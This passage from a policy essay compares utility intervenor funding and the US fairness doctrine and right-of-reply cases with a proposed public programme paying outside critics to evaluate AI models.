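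| Concentration | Ten groups received 84% (2008–2012) | Eight groups received about 65% (to January 1979) | One hearing took 92% (first three years) |

Only California's programme survives, and it makes objectors wait longest for payment. The delay may have helped to protect it politically, because the commission can point to a contribution for each award, whereas the FTC had to defend paying groups before anyone knew what they would achieve.

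### Rights of reply in newspapers and broadcasting

In *Access to the Press* (1967), the American law professor Jerome Barron argued that freedom of speech means little to people who cannot reach an audience, and that a few media owners could keep an idea out of public debate as effectively as a government censor. In his view, the First Amendment allowed courts and legislators to open the press to outsiders, for example by barring newspapers from arbitrarily refusing letters and political advertisements.

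Under the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949, broadcasters had to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. They could generally choose who presented those views, but the FCC's personal attack rule gave the person attacked a right to reply. A station that attacked someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a public issue had to notify the person within a week, supply a recording or summary of the attack, and offer airtime for a response.

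The Supreme Court upheld these duties in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast a conservative preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused to give Cook free time to answer. The Court reasoned that because radio frequencies were scarce, the government could require licence holders to share them. The station argued that such duties would make broadcasters avoid controversy. The justices thought this speculative but said they would reconsider if experience proved it right.

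Five years later, the Court refused to extend the idea to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), a union leader running for the Florida legislature relied on a state law that entitled candidates to a free reply when a newspaper attacked them. Barron argued the case for him. The justices described the concentration of newspaper ownership at length but ruled against him unanimously, holding that the government may not tell editors what to print. They also thought editors might publish fewer attacks if they had to give up space after each one.

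The fairness doctrine ended in 1987 after a dispute over advertisements for a nuclear plant. A television station in Syracuse, New York, had run advertisements calling the plant a sound investment, and a local peace group complained that the station had not broadcast the opposing view. The FCC at first agreed with the group, but it abandoned the doctrine in the same case after a court told it to consider whether the doctrine was constitutional. Congress had voted a few weeks earlier to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan had vetoed the bill.

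In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the claim that the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy. They compared the formats of American radio stations before and after the doctrine ended in 1987, and found that news, talk and public affairs programming grew substantially afterwards, as one would expect if the claim were true.

The timing is suggestive, but two other changes favored talk radio. Listeners had been leaving AM for FM, where music sounded better, which gave AM owners a reason to switch to talk, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. A count of formats also doesn't show whether a station's listeners heard more than one side. It is weak evidence about the right of reply itself, because the personal attack rule stayed in force until 2000, after the period Hazlett and Sosa studied.

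A right of reply gave the weaker party an audience, but nobody had to consider the reply or act on it, and the reply did not have to be accurate or useful. The publisher paid for the reply, so its costs rose with the amount of criticism it published. A station that gave 15 minutes of free time to answer each 15-minute attack would spend 30 minutes of airtime per attack, while a station that avoided the subject would spend none.

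Well-organised groups could also exploit the system. Fred Friendly, a former television executive, later reported that the Democratic Party had supported Cook's work and encouraged such demands for airtime as part of a campaign against conservative stations.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In AI evaluation, as in a utility case, the company holds most of the records, the evidence is technical, and each person affected usually has too little at stake to pay for an investigation. Expertise is also concentrated in a few organisations, so a fund for AI critics would probably send much of its money to groups like METR and Apollo Research, as California's does to The Utility Reform Network. Some of that money would reward skill, and a cap like the one Congress imposed on the FTC could exclude the few teams able to do the hardest tests. Reserving part of the fund for first-time applicants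 might be better.

The biggest difference is that AI critics usually have no case to join. A utility cannot raise its prices until its regulator decides, but an American developer can generally release a model without asking anyone. Without a case, paying a critic to prepare evidence would achieve little more than paying for a research paper. The EU's AI Act allows complaints and alerts, but they do not oblige the European Commission to investigate.

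Legislators could create a forum by having a regulator open a public file for each major model, accept evidence from outsiders and publish a reasoned answer by a deadline. American agencies already have to respond to significant comments when they make rules. Such a forum would be much weaker than a power to block a release, but the regulator could not ignore a well-supported finding without explaining why. The deadline would have to be short, because a hearing as long as Ontario Hydro's could outlast the model it was about.

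Eligibility rules would also need to change for an AI programme. California pays representatives of customers, and the FTC rejected researchers who represented nobody. Many of the best AI evaluators are such researchers, and the people a model harms may not be its customers. The programme could fund evidence and representation separately, so that neither a university group nor a group of patients would have to provide both.

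California's merit test would work for critics who find faults but could penalize those who look carefully and find none. Suppose one test in five reveals a serious problem, and the regulator reimburses only those tests. Because it pays no more than their reasonable cost, evaluators would lose 80% of their spending on average. They would also have a reason to exaggerate doubtful results. A regulator could avoid this by approving the test plan in advance and paying for competent work whatever the result, much as California's commission sometimes gives credit for arguments it rejects.

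Evaluators would also need some of the money early. At the average recovery rate for California's smaller claimants, a group that spent $30,000 on processing power would get back about $20,000, possibly years later. The FTC's practice of approving one stage at a time is a reasonable compromise. The regulator could pay for a first round of tests, check the work, and then decide whether to fund more.

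Barron's remedy fits AI less well because AI critics can already publish. The Mount Sinai group, for example, reached doctors and journalists without OpenAI's help. A law could still require developers to post critics' findings next to their own safety claims, where customers would see them. But developers already raise compelled-speech objections, and *Tornillo* would strengthen them.

The history of the fairness doctrine also suggests being careful about what triggers a duty to answer. If developers had to respond to critics only when they published a safety claim, they could avoid the duty by publishing fewer claims. A duty that began when they released a model would not create that incentive.
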